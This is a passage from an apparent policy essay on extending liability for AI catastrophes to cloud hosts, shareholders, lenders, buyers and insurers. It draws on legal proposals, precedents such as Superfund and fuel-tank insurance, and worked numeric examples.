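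Liability for breaching specified duties costs a compliant provider the least and can still create a strong incentive. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand, a provider would spend up to $90 million on the required checks to avoid a possible $90 billion bill. A duty to act only on known dangers, however, would give providers a reason not to look for them. The law could avoid this by requiring providers to verify who owns the customer or to collect its test results. US export regulations address the problem directly by letting officials infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided the facts.

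The duties also depend on hosts facing a real risk of liability. In 1998 Congress offered internet providers protection from copyright claims if they adopted and reasonably carried out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor argued that the *Cox* ruling made this offer pointless, because providers no longer face the liability it protected them from. A law that shielded hosts from liability if they checked their customers would fail in the same way if courts would never hold hosts liable anyway.

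Fixed duties do little to meet Tirole's condition that a third party know more than the government, because a provider following an official checklist has no reason to look for dangers that aren't on it. The checks can still be useful. Luo (2026), writing about hostile operations that use AI but fall short of armed force, argues that governments should not rely only on liability after the harm and that controls on computing give them practical tools for acting earlier.

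A company that only rents out chips can see who its customers are and how much computing power they use, so duties to check and record that information suit it better than open-ended liability for what a model later does. A host that runs the model and earns money from each request can monitor how people use it, block individual users and withdraw the model. There is a much stronger case for giving such a host a capped share of strict liability, reduced if it obtains independent tests. The cap could rise with the host's revenue from the model, so that serving a small customer would not expose the host to $5 billion in liability.

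## Investors, controlling owners and buyers of AI developers

Amazon and Google host Anthropic's models and also own part of the company. A law that made cloud hosts liable would not change their liability as shareholders, because limited liability would still cap their losses on their shares. Three proposals by American law professors would change that rule for claims by accident victims, but they differ over whether to hold every shareholder liable or only those in control.

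### Three ways to charge shareholders

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argued for pro rata liability, under which each shareholder pays a share of the damages the company cannot pay, in proportion to its ownership. In their example, a fire leaves a hotel company $200 million short of what it owes. An investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million, even if the other owners could pay nothing. Under joint and several liability, the same investor could owe the full $200 million. Shareholders would keep limited liability for loans and other contracts, because a lender can study the company's finances and charge for the risk, while an accident victim cannot.

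Shareholders might sell as soon as they heard of a disaster, so the rule needs a cut-off date. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when the first of three events occurred: victims filed their claims, managers learned that claims were very likely, or the company dissolved without a successor that had agreed to take on its debts.

Mendelson (2002), in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, objects that pro rata liability is too lenient on controlling owners. They can push a company into risky projects and often gain more from them than their percentage of the shares, for example through tax advantages, but would pay only that percentage of the damage. She would make any shareholder with the capacity to control the company liable for all the damages the company could not pay, jointly with any other such shareholders. Everyone else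 would keep limited liability. A majority shareholder would always count as controlling. For smaller holdings she cites the American Law Institute, which presumes control above 25%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has noted a common belief that 20% of the votes is usually enough in a widely held company. A shareholder with the capacity to control could not avoid liability by staying passive, as banks feared would be true of them after *Fleet Factors*.

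Mendelson's best example is Dow Corning, which filed for bankruptcy in 1995 because of claims over silicone breast implants. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of it, and all its directors were current or former officers or directors of its owners. Courts still refused to pierce the corporate veil. Under Mendelson's rule, both owners would have been liable for whatever Dow Corning could not pay.

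LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, builds on Mendelson's rule but requires actual control, not just the capacity to control. His rule also covers people who control a company without owning shares, and it holds liable whoever was in control when the company acted wrongfully, even if the harm came later. He proposes a federal law that would make controllers anywhere in the world accept the jurisdiction of US courts and would ban those with unpaid judgments from doing business in the United States. LoPucki names AI among the technologies that could cause ever larger disasters.

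### A shortfall of $200 billion

Suppose a catastrophe leaves a developer $200 billion short of what it owes. Its founder runs the company and owns 30% of the shares. A cloud company owns 25% but has never tried to influence the developer's decisions. Large US funds own another 30%, and small or foreign investors own the remaining 15%. The founder has $10 billion outside the developer. The cloud company and the funds can pay whatever they owe, but courts can collect only half of what the small or foreign investors owe.

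| Who pays | Pro rata ($ billion) | Capacity to control ($ billion) | Actual control ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10 (owes 60) | 10 | 10 |
| Cloud company | 50 | 190 | 0 |
| Large funds | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Small and foreign investors | 15 (owe 30) | 0 | 0 |
| Left unpaid | 65 | 0 | 190 |

Under the two control rules, the amount victims recover depends almost entirely on the cloud company's stake and involvement. If it had directed the developer's decisions, victims would recover everything under either rule. If it had owned 9% and taken no part in those decisions, they would probably get only the founder's $10 billion. The cloud company would therefore have a strong reason to hold fewer shares or avoid involvement. Pro rata liability gives it less reason to do either, and selling shares to another solvent investor would not reduce what victims recover.

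### Objections to charging shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability hides how often tort victims go unpaid. Its defenders doubt that this happens much, since tort claims have bankrupted few large companies. But if a company with $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, its victims may settle for $2.5 billion, because they could never collect more than $3 billion. The company survives, and nobody records a failure to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman also point to asbestos, which had bankrupted eleven major companies by 1991. A $1.7 billion trust for victims of one of them, Johns-Manville, ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

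Collecting from thousands of shareholders would be slow and expensive. Janet Cooper Alexander, a law professor at Stanford, warns that under state law victims might have to bring many proceedings in many courts. Mendelson adds that if one shareholder owned 51% and small investors owned the rest, victims would probably give up after collecting the 51%. Hansmann and Kraakman reply in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* (1992) that Congress could send all the claims to a single court and make shareholders who refused to pay bear the costs of collection. That would help more with large funds than with small holdings, but the rule can still work if a court reaches most of the shares.

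Joseph Grundfest, also of Stanford, raised a harder problem in 1992. He predicted that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom US courts cannot reach, while other investors used options and similar contracts to get nearly the same returns without owning shares. Companies could also raise money through convertible bonds, which behave like shares but are formally debt. Hansmann and Kraakman think courts could treat these bonds as shares when a company had clearly used them to escape liability. They concede that foreign shareholders are the hardest case, and suggest requiring investors within reach of US courts to hold, say, 60% of the shares in risky industries.

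LoPucki's ban on doing business in the United States would work better against a foreign cloud company or state investment fund with a lot of American business to lose. It would do little to an individual who had already lost everything, or to a foreign developer that released a model for anyone to download and earned nothing in the United States.

Limited liability also lets people spread their savings over many companies without risking everything on any one of them. Pro rata liability preserves most of this benefit if damages are modest relative to the company's value. Hansmann and Kraakman thought damages would rarely exceed a company's value by more than five times, in which case someone with $5,000 of shares might have to pay another $25,000. Mendelson questions the basis for that figure, and the damages caused by a small AI developer could far exceed it. If a start-up worth $50 million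 caused a loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's, about $125 billion, an investor who had paid $500,000 for 1% would owe about $1.25 billion. Diversification also helps less if the catastrophe reduces the value of chip makers, cloud companies and other developers in the same portfolio.

The remaining objection is that investors would stop funding useful projects. The rise in the cost of capital would depend on the size of the possible shortfall relative to the company's value. For a developer worth $1 trillion, a yearly risk of one in a thousand of a $200 billion shortfall would cost shareholders an expected $200 million a year, or 0.02% of the company's value. For a start-up worth $100 million, the same risk of a $10 billion shortfall would cost shareholders an expected $10 million a year, or 10% of the company's value, which few investors would accept.

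Hansmann and Kraakman see no reason to assume that companies that can exist only at their victims' expense should exist. LoPucki cites Simkovic's estimate, in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (2018), that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto others in 2017. But that estimate covers the whole economy, and some AI start-ups may benefit the public far more than they benefit their investors, so the public would lose if liability put them out of business.

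*Incorporating Responsibility* (Verstein, 2024) proposes making the state where a company is incorporated pay the company's unpaid tort claims, to protect both investors and victims. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, earns about $2 billion a year from chartering companies. It could pay the claims from ordinary accidents, but $200 billion in unpaid claims would cost nearly $200,000 per resident.

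### Evidence from banks, California and England

Federal and state law imposed double liability on shareholders in American banks from 1865 to 1932, according to Carney's *Limited Liability* (1998). If a bank failed, its shareholders could owe up to the face value of their shares on top of losing their investment. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found in a 1992 study that the officials winding up failed national banks collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders.

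The best evidence that extra shareholder liability made banks safer comes from comparing states with different rules. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter and colleagues compared around 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had limited liability got into distress 29% more often than those whose shareholders faced extra liability.

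The evidence from extra liability for bank shareholders is encouraging for supporters of shareholder liability, but those shareholders were often local people who knew the managers, and their extra liability was capped. Bank failures are also much more common than AI catastrophes, so the shareholders had plenty of warning that they might have to pay.

California went further and made shareholders liable pro rata, with no cap, from 1849 until 1931, a period in which its economy grew enormously. When the state switched to limited liability, the economist Mark Weinstein found no clear change in the share prices of California companies, which suggests that investors had not seen the old rule as a great burden. However, Hansmann and Kraakman note that tort claims against shareholders seem to have been rare in that era. California's experience therefore shows that companies can raise money under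 pro rata liability when disasters are unlikely, but it is weak evidence of how investors would act if they expected one.

English history provides some evidence that unlimited liability deters investment. By 1844 England had almost 1,000 joint-stock companies with unlimited liability, some with thousands of shareholders. But Carney reports that unlimited liability put off wealthy investors in particular, and that more companies registered after Parliament introduced limited liability in 1855. Shareholders in the unlimited companies had joint and several liability, so the richest had the most to fear.

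A modern form of double liability could be a compromise. The face value of a modern share is usually a fraction of a cent, so the law would have to use the price the company received for it. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public offering, according to Mowshowitz, and it received another $117.6 billion from the offering and the private sale to suppliers. Its shareholders would be liable for up to about $259 billion on top of what they had invested. If courts collected half, as with the banks, victims would get about $130 billion. No investor would face unlimited liability, but the rule would add little at a start-up that had raised only a few million dollars.

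### Who controls an AI developer

Anthropic separates ownership from control. Its seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board and also has no right to profits. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and the public holds ordinary shares that together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

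Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. The table applies the three rules to a $200 billion shortfall.

| | Pro rata | Capacity to control | Actual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | owe about $20 billion together | probably liable for everything | probably liable for everything |
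| Trust and trustees | owe nothing | unclear | liable if they in fact control the company |
| Amazon and Google | owe their percentage | probably owe nothing | liable only if they direct decisions |
| Public shareholders | owe their percentage | owe nothing | owe nothing |

The founders' arrangement illustrates Mendelson's objection to pro rata liability. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and could give away 98% and still keep a say over the controlling vote. A founder who kept only 2% would owe about $57 million of the $200 billion. Either control rule would make the founders liable for the full amount, but victims could collect little of it, because most of a founder's wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares, which a catastrophe on that scale would make worthless.

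It is unclear whether the trust controls Anthropic. The power to elect a majority of the board would normally amount to control, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Either way, holding the trustees liable would be a mistake. Shareholder liability is meant to correct the temptation to take risks for profit, and the trustees get no share of the profit. They could never pay $200 billion, and few sensible people would serve if they might owe it.

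OpenAI divides control differently. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company's business and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%. Later fundraising has presumably reduced both percentages. Microsoft's stake was above the American Law Institute's 25% threshold for presuming control, but the foundation appoints the board, so Microsoft could argue that it had no capacity to control OpenAI. The foundation could hardly make that argument, but its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, which would probably lose much of their value after a catastrophe for which OpenAI was liable.

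Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders, since they have no votes but Anthropic needs the computing power they provide. Mendelson's rule does not cover this influence because it applies only to control that comes from ownership. LoPucki's could cover a supplier that dictated the developer's decisions, but that would again give suppliers a reason not to insist on safety tests. Pro rata liability avoids this problem because a shareholder owes the same amount however closely it watches the company.

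A law that made both hosts and shareholders liable would also have to say whether a company that is both must pay both amounts. Suppose a cloud company hosts a developer's models and owns 10% of the developer's shares. If its liability as host is capped at $5 billion and shareholders are liable pro rata for a $200 billion shortfall, it could owe $5 billion as host and $20 billion as a shareholder, for a total of $25 billion. Requiring both payments is reasonable, since the company profits in both roles, but it would make suppliers less willing to invest in the developers they know best.

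### Lenders and contaminated collateral

Lenders finance much of the computing power that developers rent. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. A data-centre company can borrow against such a lease to pay for buildings and chips, then repay the loan from the rent.

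Bellon's finding that liable lenders made borrowers pollute less applies poorly to data-centre loans. A bank with a mortgage on a factory can have the soil tested, and contamination lowers the value of the site it would get if the borrower defaulted. The chips that secure a data-centre loan are worth as much as any others, and are safe for the next customer to use, even if they trained a recklessly developed model. The lender also deals with the developer's landlord, not the developer, so it may have no right to see the developer's safety tests.

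Suppose a bank lends $20 billion for a data centre, and the law makes it liable for up to $200 billion of harm caused by the tenant's models. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe that large were one in a thousand, the bank would need an extra $200 million a year, or one percentage point of interest, to cover its expected losses. It would charge careful and careless tenants the same rate unless the lease gave it access to safety information. A loan guarantee further weakens a lender's incentive to monitor safety. Lenders whose loans Broadcom has guaranteed, for example, have more reason to study Broadcom's finances than Anthropic's safety practices.

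Model weights are a closer match for contaminated land. A developer could pledge them as collateral for a loan, and they might contain a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor that lets an attacker control the model. A lender that might have to take possession of them would want to test them first. Unlike land, however, weights can exist in thousands of copies, so taking the developer's copy would not stop harm from the others. Weights also lose value within months as better models appear, so a lender has less reason to protect their resale value than that of land. A better way to involve lenders would be to charge those that lend directly to developers and can write testing and security requirements into the loan.

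### Buying a developer, or only its staff and weights

A company that merges with a developer takes on claims over every model the developer has released, including claims nobody has foreseen. Buyers often prefer to keep the developer as a separate subsidiary, which leaves the claims with the developer.

Several large companies have licensed a start-up's models and hired its staff without buying the company. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million for such a deal with Inflection in 2024, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for one with Character.AI that August. The start-up continues to exist but loses many of the people who built its models.

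A lawsuit over Character.AI suggests how victims might hold a larger company liable for an AI developer's product. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over her son's suicide, which happened about five months before Google licensed Character.AI's technology. In May 2025 the judge let several claims against Google proceed because of its alleged part in developing the product, rather than the later licence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

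Without such earlier involvement, victims would probably have only the start-up to sue. Suppose a start-up releases a model, then licenses it and transfers its staff to another company for $2 billion. The start-up pays the money to its shareholders and keeps $50 million. Two years later, the old model causes $10 billion of harm, and the start-up can pay only 0.5% of that. Ordinary successor liability rules would not usually make the licensee liable, since the start-up still exists and its shareholders received cash rather than shares in the licensee. Mendelson explains that recovering the money from shareholders is also difficult, because victims generally have to show that the company knew or should have known about their claims when it paid the money out.

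If the start-up had dissolved, victims could have sued its former shareholders for the $2 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman note that states commonly allow such suits for three to five years. Owners therefore have a reason not to dissolve the empty company.

The three shareholder proposals treat this case differently because their timing rules differ. Under pro rata liability, the original owners could avoid liability by selling their shares in the empty company before anyone expected a claim. Mendelson would hold liable whoever had the capacity to control the company at the time of "the occurrence", which could mean either the release or the disaster. LoPucki's rule handles delayed harm best because, if releasing the model was wrongful, whoever controlled the developer at the time of release would remain liable even after selling everything.

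A bankrupt developer could sell its weights free of its debts. People later harmed by copies the developer had already released might then have nobody to sue, unless a court let them sue the buyer because they had not received proper notice of the sale, as in the General Motors case. The buyer would be responsible for its own use of the weights, so victims could sue it for negligence if it ran the model without testing it and a hidden flaw caused harm. But owning dangerous weights would not by itself make the buyer liable, because no AI law holds current owners liable as Superfund does for contaminated sites.

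### What exempting buyers would do

If lawmakers made buyers liable for harm from a developer's earlier releases, they would deter some purchases, as Congress found with contaminated land. Suppose a failing developer's business is worth $4 billion to a rich buyer, but there is a 10% chance that models already in use will cause $50 billion of harm. A liable buyer would expect to pay $5 billion in damages, more than the business is worth, so it would not buy. The staff would leave, and nobody would be there to fix the models or warn their users.

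An exemption like the one for buyers of contaminated land would save the business. The buyer would have to test the models before the purchase and take reasonable steps afterwards, such as repairing the copies it could reach. The exemption should cover only copies that the seller had already released, because a company that runs a model chooses to keep running it, whereas buried waste can leak without any decision by the new owner.

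Sellers would take less care, however, if buyers were exempt from liability. If the developer could have halved the risk, to 5%, before releasing its models, a liable buyer would have paid $1.5 billion for the business instead of nothing. An exempt buyer would pay $4 billion either way. Chen found that the land exemption reduced pollution, apparently because it gave weak firms more to lose. Owners who could sell a developer for $4 billion would likewise have more to lose from a catastrophe before the sale, but not from one after it.

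A court could hold back part of the sale price for future victims and return it to the sellers if no harm occurred, but this would be a weak substitute for making the buyer liable. If the court held back $1 billion, the same precaution would be worth only $50 million to the sellers, compared with $1.5 billion if the buyer were liable. LoPucki's rule could restore more of the sellers' incentive to take precautions, because the people who controlled the release would stay liable with everything they owned.

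Existing investors make the exemption harder to design. The version for land excludes buyers affiliated with a liable party, but if Anthropic failed, the companies best able to rescue it would include Amazon and Google, which already own shares in it, supply it and know its technology. Excluding them might leave no buyer, but exempting them unconditionally would let them keep the useful part of a business they had helped to finance while its victims divided what was left. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt an existing shareholder only if it first paid its pro rata share of the shortfall.

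## Insurers

An insurer agrees in advance to cover a stated risk up to a limit in return for a premium, and it can refuse a customer altogether. Suppliers and shareholders, by contrast, would owe money under extended liability whether or not they had agreed to it. An insurer also has to price the danger itself, whereas a chip supplier acquires the risk as a by-product of its sales. Regulators check that insurers could pay their claims. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

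### A distant loss as a yearly bill

Suppose a start-up with $50 million has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and a precaution costing $1 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the start-up can lose only its $50 million, so the precaution saves it an average of $250,000 a year. That is less than the precaution costs, so the start-up doesn't take it. If the law requires the start-up to carry $500 million of cover, an insurer that breaks even charges $5 million a year without the precaution and $2.5 million with it, so spending $1 million on the precaution saves the start-up $2.5 million in premiums.

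The firm would not buy this policy voluntarily, because the $5 million premium would spare it an expected loss of only $500,000 a year. The rest of the premium would pay to protect other people. Trout therefore considers a legal mandate necessary for firms that cannot pay for the harm they might cause.

The mandate backfires if the insurer cannot tell whether the start-up has taken the precaution. The premium is then $5 million either way and the insurer pays for the whole accident, so the start-up loses even the $250,000 incentive it had to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. One remedy is a policy that pays only after the company has used up its own money, which keeps the start-up's $50 million at risk.

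### Superfund and old liability policies

Before the Superfund law existed, insurers sold many of the policies that later paid for its clean-ups. American companies had long bought general liability insurance. By the late 1960s, the standard wording covered damage that the policyholder neither expected nor intended, including damage from repeated exposure. A policy paid for damage that happened while it was in force, even if the claim came decades later. In the early 1970s, insurers began to exclude pollution unless its release was "sudden and accidental".

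After 1980, companies facing clean-up bills searched their files for old policies. Many of these policies had a clause that excluded pollution unless its release was "sudden and accidental". Insurers argued that a leak lasting twenty years was not sudden, and policyholders replied that the word could mean unexpected. Georgia's Supreme Court sided with policyholders in 1989, and the highest court in Massachusetts sided with insurers in 1990. In 1993, New Jersey's Supreme Court found that the industry had told state regulators the clause only clarified existing cover, and refused to let insurers use it to cut that cover drastically.

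The parties also fought over whether clean-up costs were "damages", whether a letter from the EPA was a "suit" that the insurer had to defend, and which years' policies should pay. Suppose a leak did $30 million of damage evenly over thirty years, and the company had insurance for only fifteen of them. In some states the company could collect the whole sum from the insurer of any one covered year, up to the policy's limit. In others it could collect $15 million and had to pay the rest itself. The large sums at stake in each question help explain why disputes took 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims in the late 1980s.

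In the mid-1980s the insurance industry rewrote its standard policy to exclude nearly all pollution, whether sudden or gradual. Specialist cover was scarce for several years and then grew in the 1990s. The new policies typically named the sites they covered, set a fixed limit, and paid only for claims made during the policy period. Insurers could inspect a site before agreeing to cover it.

Superfund did get money for clean-ups out of the old policies. But an insurer that had collected a premium in 1965 could not go back and charge more for leaking drums, or ask the owner to move them. The experience gave insurers a reason to stop covering pollution.

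Retroactive liability can also make policyholders less careful. Boyd and Kunreuther (1995) showed this for petrol stations with underground tanks in *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk*. Suppose the owner of a station worth $300,000 could spend $20,000 on a better tank, cutting the chance of a $250,000 leak from 20% to 5%. The new tank saves $37,500 in expected costs, so the owner buys it. If the owner first has to pay $200,000 for an old leak, they have only $100,000 left to lose. The new tank then saves them only $15,000, which is less than its price, so they don't buy it. Boyd and Kunreuther concluded that public money for past leaks could encourage future care, provided the government did not also pay for new leaks. They doubted that governments would keep to that limit.

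The AI LEAD Act raises the same problem because it would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment. Insurers that had priced policies for negligence claims could have to pay claims under a new statute. A law that applied only to harm after a fixed future date would give them time to inspect developers and set new premiums.

### Private cover and state funds for fuel tanks

Fuel tanks also provide the best-measured case of insurers reducing harm. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with $1 million of cover per leak. Boyd and Kunreuther point out that this in effect required insurance for an uninsurable risk, because so many tanks were already leaking, as many as 35% by one EPA estimate.

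Most states set up funds that met the requirement for owners. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana charged every station the same price, regardless of how likely its tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund, and station owners there had to buy private insurance.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used fourteen years of records on individual stations to compare leaks in Michigan with those in neighbouring states that kept their funds. The share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to its neighbours, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Private insurers had charged less for safer equipment, so owners closed or replaced their worst tanks before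 they leaked.

Research on insurance is often complicated by careful firms choosing different cover from careless ones. The study avoids this problem because taxpayers subsidised the state funds, so nearly every owner used the fund where there was one. Michigan also does not seem to have switched because its tanks were improving, since it expected a larger clean-up problem than other states. Owners might still have hidden leaks from insurers to avoid higher premiums. Fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak make this less likely, though an owner close to bankruptcy might have taken the risk.

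Yin and colleagues compared insurance priced by risk with a fund that charged a flat rate. Their result is strong evidence against flat charges, including any flat contribution to a common fund for AI. They did not compare insured owners with uninsured ones, so the result does not show whether insurance made owners take more care. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work where fines do not, because small firms escape fines by going bankrupt.

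The tank insurers had an easier job than AI insurers. They knew that most leaks came from corroding steel, that fibreglass tanks did not corrode, and roughly what a clean-up cost. They could also check which kind of tank a station had.

### When insurance makes customers safer

Insurers have a long record of promoting safety. LawAI, a research institute, describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick, and how car insurers later paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. In many other cases, though, insurance made people less careful or had no effect. Trout's December 2025 article tries to explain why insurance improves safety in some cases and not in others. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance but did not fund the research.

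Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. There must also be an existing problem for insurance to correct, such as firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, a race for customers, or founders who underestimate rare disasters. Insurers can add the most where a rare disaster would injure outsiders, because firms already have commercial reasons to prevent frequent small harms to their own customers.

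The insurer must then have a reason to make the effort. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer can afford to inspect a few large customers, but not thousands of small ones. It also tries harder when a single loss could ruin it, because it cannot wait for several years of claims to learn whether it set the right price. The studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites fit this account. Cover for rare, severe accidents such as oil spills seems to have reduced them, while cover for frequent small releases did little good and sometimes made pollution worse.

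Mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, have generally done more to prevent losses than insurers owned by outside investors. Specialist insurers also do better at preventing losses than general insurers. Competition can discourage prevention, because an insurer that spends $10 million learning how to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that spent nothing and can charge less.

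Liability insurers can also save money by helping customers win in court without making anyone safer. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about security breaches from victims. Another study found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued.

Trout therefore prefers clear, strict liability. Under negligence, courts often judge a firm by its industry's usual practice, so a single insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping that standard low. Trout's preference reverses the earlier comparison, in which negligence gave a developer short of money more reason to take care than strict liability did. Strict liability no longer has that weakness once an insurer covers the full loss and can see the developer's precautions, because the premium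 then gives the developer a reason to take care.

### Exclusions and cover for AI

The AI insurance market is now much like the pollution insurance market before the mid-1980s. Trout found that few ordinary policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected those policies to pay for most of the small harms seen so far, such as a chatbot's false statement or a copyright claim. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so insurers may have taken on AI risks they never priced.

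Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from their ordinary liability policies for companies. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely includes it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions and wanted only the option. If AIG does adopt them, policyholders' lawyers may quote that filing in court, as lawyers in New Jersey once quoted the industry's assurances about pollution exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US industry, has also prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

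Some insurers are selling policies written to cover AI risks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They sorted the threats into those that insurers expressly cover, those that older policies may cover without mentioning them, those that insurers are excluding, and those that private insurance doesn't normally handle.

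Existing insurance would mostly not cover a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that current policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a developer whose model brought down a power grid might collect nothing. Policies also cap the payout for a single error, often far below the total limit. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, so it could collect at most that amount, and might collect much less for a particular disaster.

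Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in September 2026 that the insurers' retreat threatens to slow innovation, and proposed government measures to help build a strong American market. He wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI product mainly needs cover for ordinary mistakes, and a market that supplied it could flourish while excluding every catastrophe. Catastrophe cover is what insurers least want to sell, so victims need the government to require it.

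### Whether insurers could price an AI catastrophe

Trout would require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions, from an insurer with a high credit rating. Developers could not use an insurer they own (a captive), because it would have little reason to question its parent. He contrasts this with a mandate for $100 million of general AI cover across thousands of businesses, which insurers would probably meet with standard policies and little inspection.

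His preferred mandate meets several of his conditions because it involves large policies, few customers and rare disasters. The main obstacles are the lack of loss data, the chance of many claims at once, a shortage of capital, and the difficulty of inspecting a model.

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. Trout argues that they can still price a rare event if they know it might happen. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Cyber insurers also survived 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion of insured losses. Their claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. But as Trout acknowledges, this was partly because of low coverage limits and exclusions for the worst cases. His mandate would forbid such exclusions,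 so the cyber record is only modest support for it.

An insurer also relies on its customers not all having accidents at once. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and each customer has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. If the accidents are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims, or $100 million, and will very rarely see more than twenty. If every customer uses the same model and a flaw in it causes them all to claim in full, the insurer owes $10 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies dependence on a few model providers as a growing threat to insurability. Insuring the developer instead of its customers puts the risk in one place, where an insurer can see it, but does not reduce the possible loss.

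Trout estimates that any company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, and only by combining several very large policies. Insurers told him that they might cover an AI developer for a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that coverage much beyond $500 million would probably be unavailable. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they don't, forcing insurers to cover them jointly.

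At those prices, the start-up with $50 million would pay $30 million to $50 million a year for its $500 million of cover, instead of the $5 million in the example. Requiring it to buy that cover would put it out of business. Trout would spare such firms by applying the mandate only to frontier developers, or by letting the required cover grow with a developer's activity, but without insurance, their victims are the least likely to be compensated. For Anthropic, a 10% premium on $2 billion of cover would be $200 million a year, which is small compared with the roughly $250 billion of cash it had after selling shares in November 2026. The premium alone would hardly change its behaviour, so any improvement in safety at a developer that rich would have to come mainly from the insurer's inspections and requirements.

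Insurers have some advantages as inspectors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to proposals that would let developers choose private bodies to certify their safety, because the certifiers would depend on them for business. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it loses its own money if it is too lenient. It can also set conditions before it takes on the risk, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication.

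Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. They expect premiums to depend on simple facts such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Trout agrees that this may happen, but argues that even a crude premium makes it more expensive to release models widely, and so may slow a race that is moving too fast. This benefit is weaker than the one in Michigan, where owners who bought better tanks paid less for insurance. To match it, an insurer would need to see a developer's tests and employ people who understood them. Most such people now work for developers, so Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to a mutual insurer.

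Harm can also occur years after a model's release. A developer might release a downloadable model in 2027 and close in 2028, and copies of the model might cause a disaster in 2030. A policy that covers only claims made in 2027 would pay nothing, while one that covers any later harm would leave the insurer exposed for years after it could no longer inspect the developer or raise its premium. Insurers suffered enormous losses from asbestos in this way. A mandate for downloadable models would have to make the developer pay at release for several years of cover.

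### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also buy cover from investors. Insurers do this to protect themselves against large hurricanes by issuing catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if the hurricane happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors would pay into a separate company that kept the money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go towards compensation. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond ended.

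Investors in a $500 million bond with an expected loss of 2% a year, or $10 million, would want much more than that in return because they can hardly measure the risk. AI Frontiers adds four to six times the expected loss to the loss itself, which gives a coupon of 10–14%, or $50 million to $70 million a year. At 12%, the developer would have paid investors $500 million after a little over eight years. A rich developer could do better by putting $500 million of its own into a trust for victims and keeping the interest.

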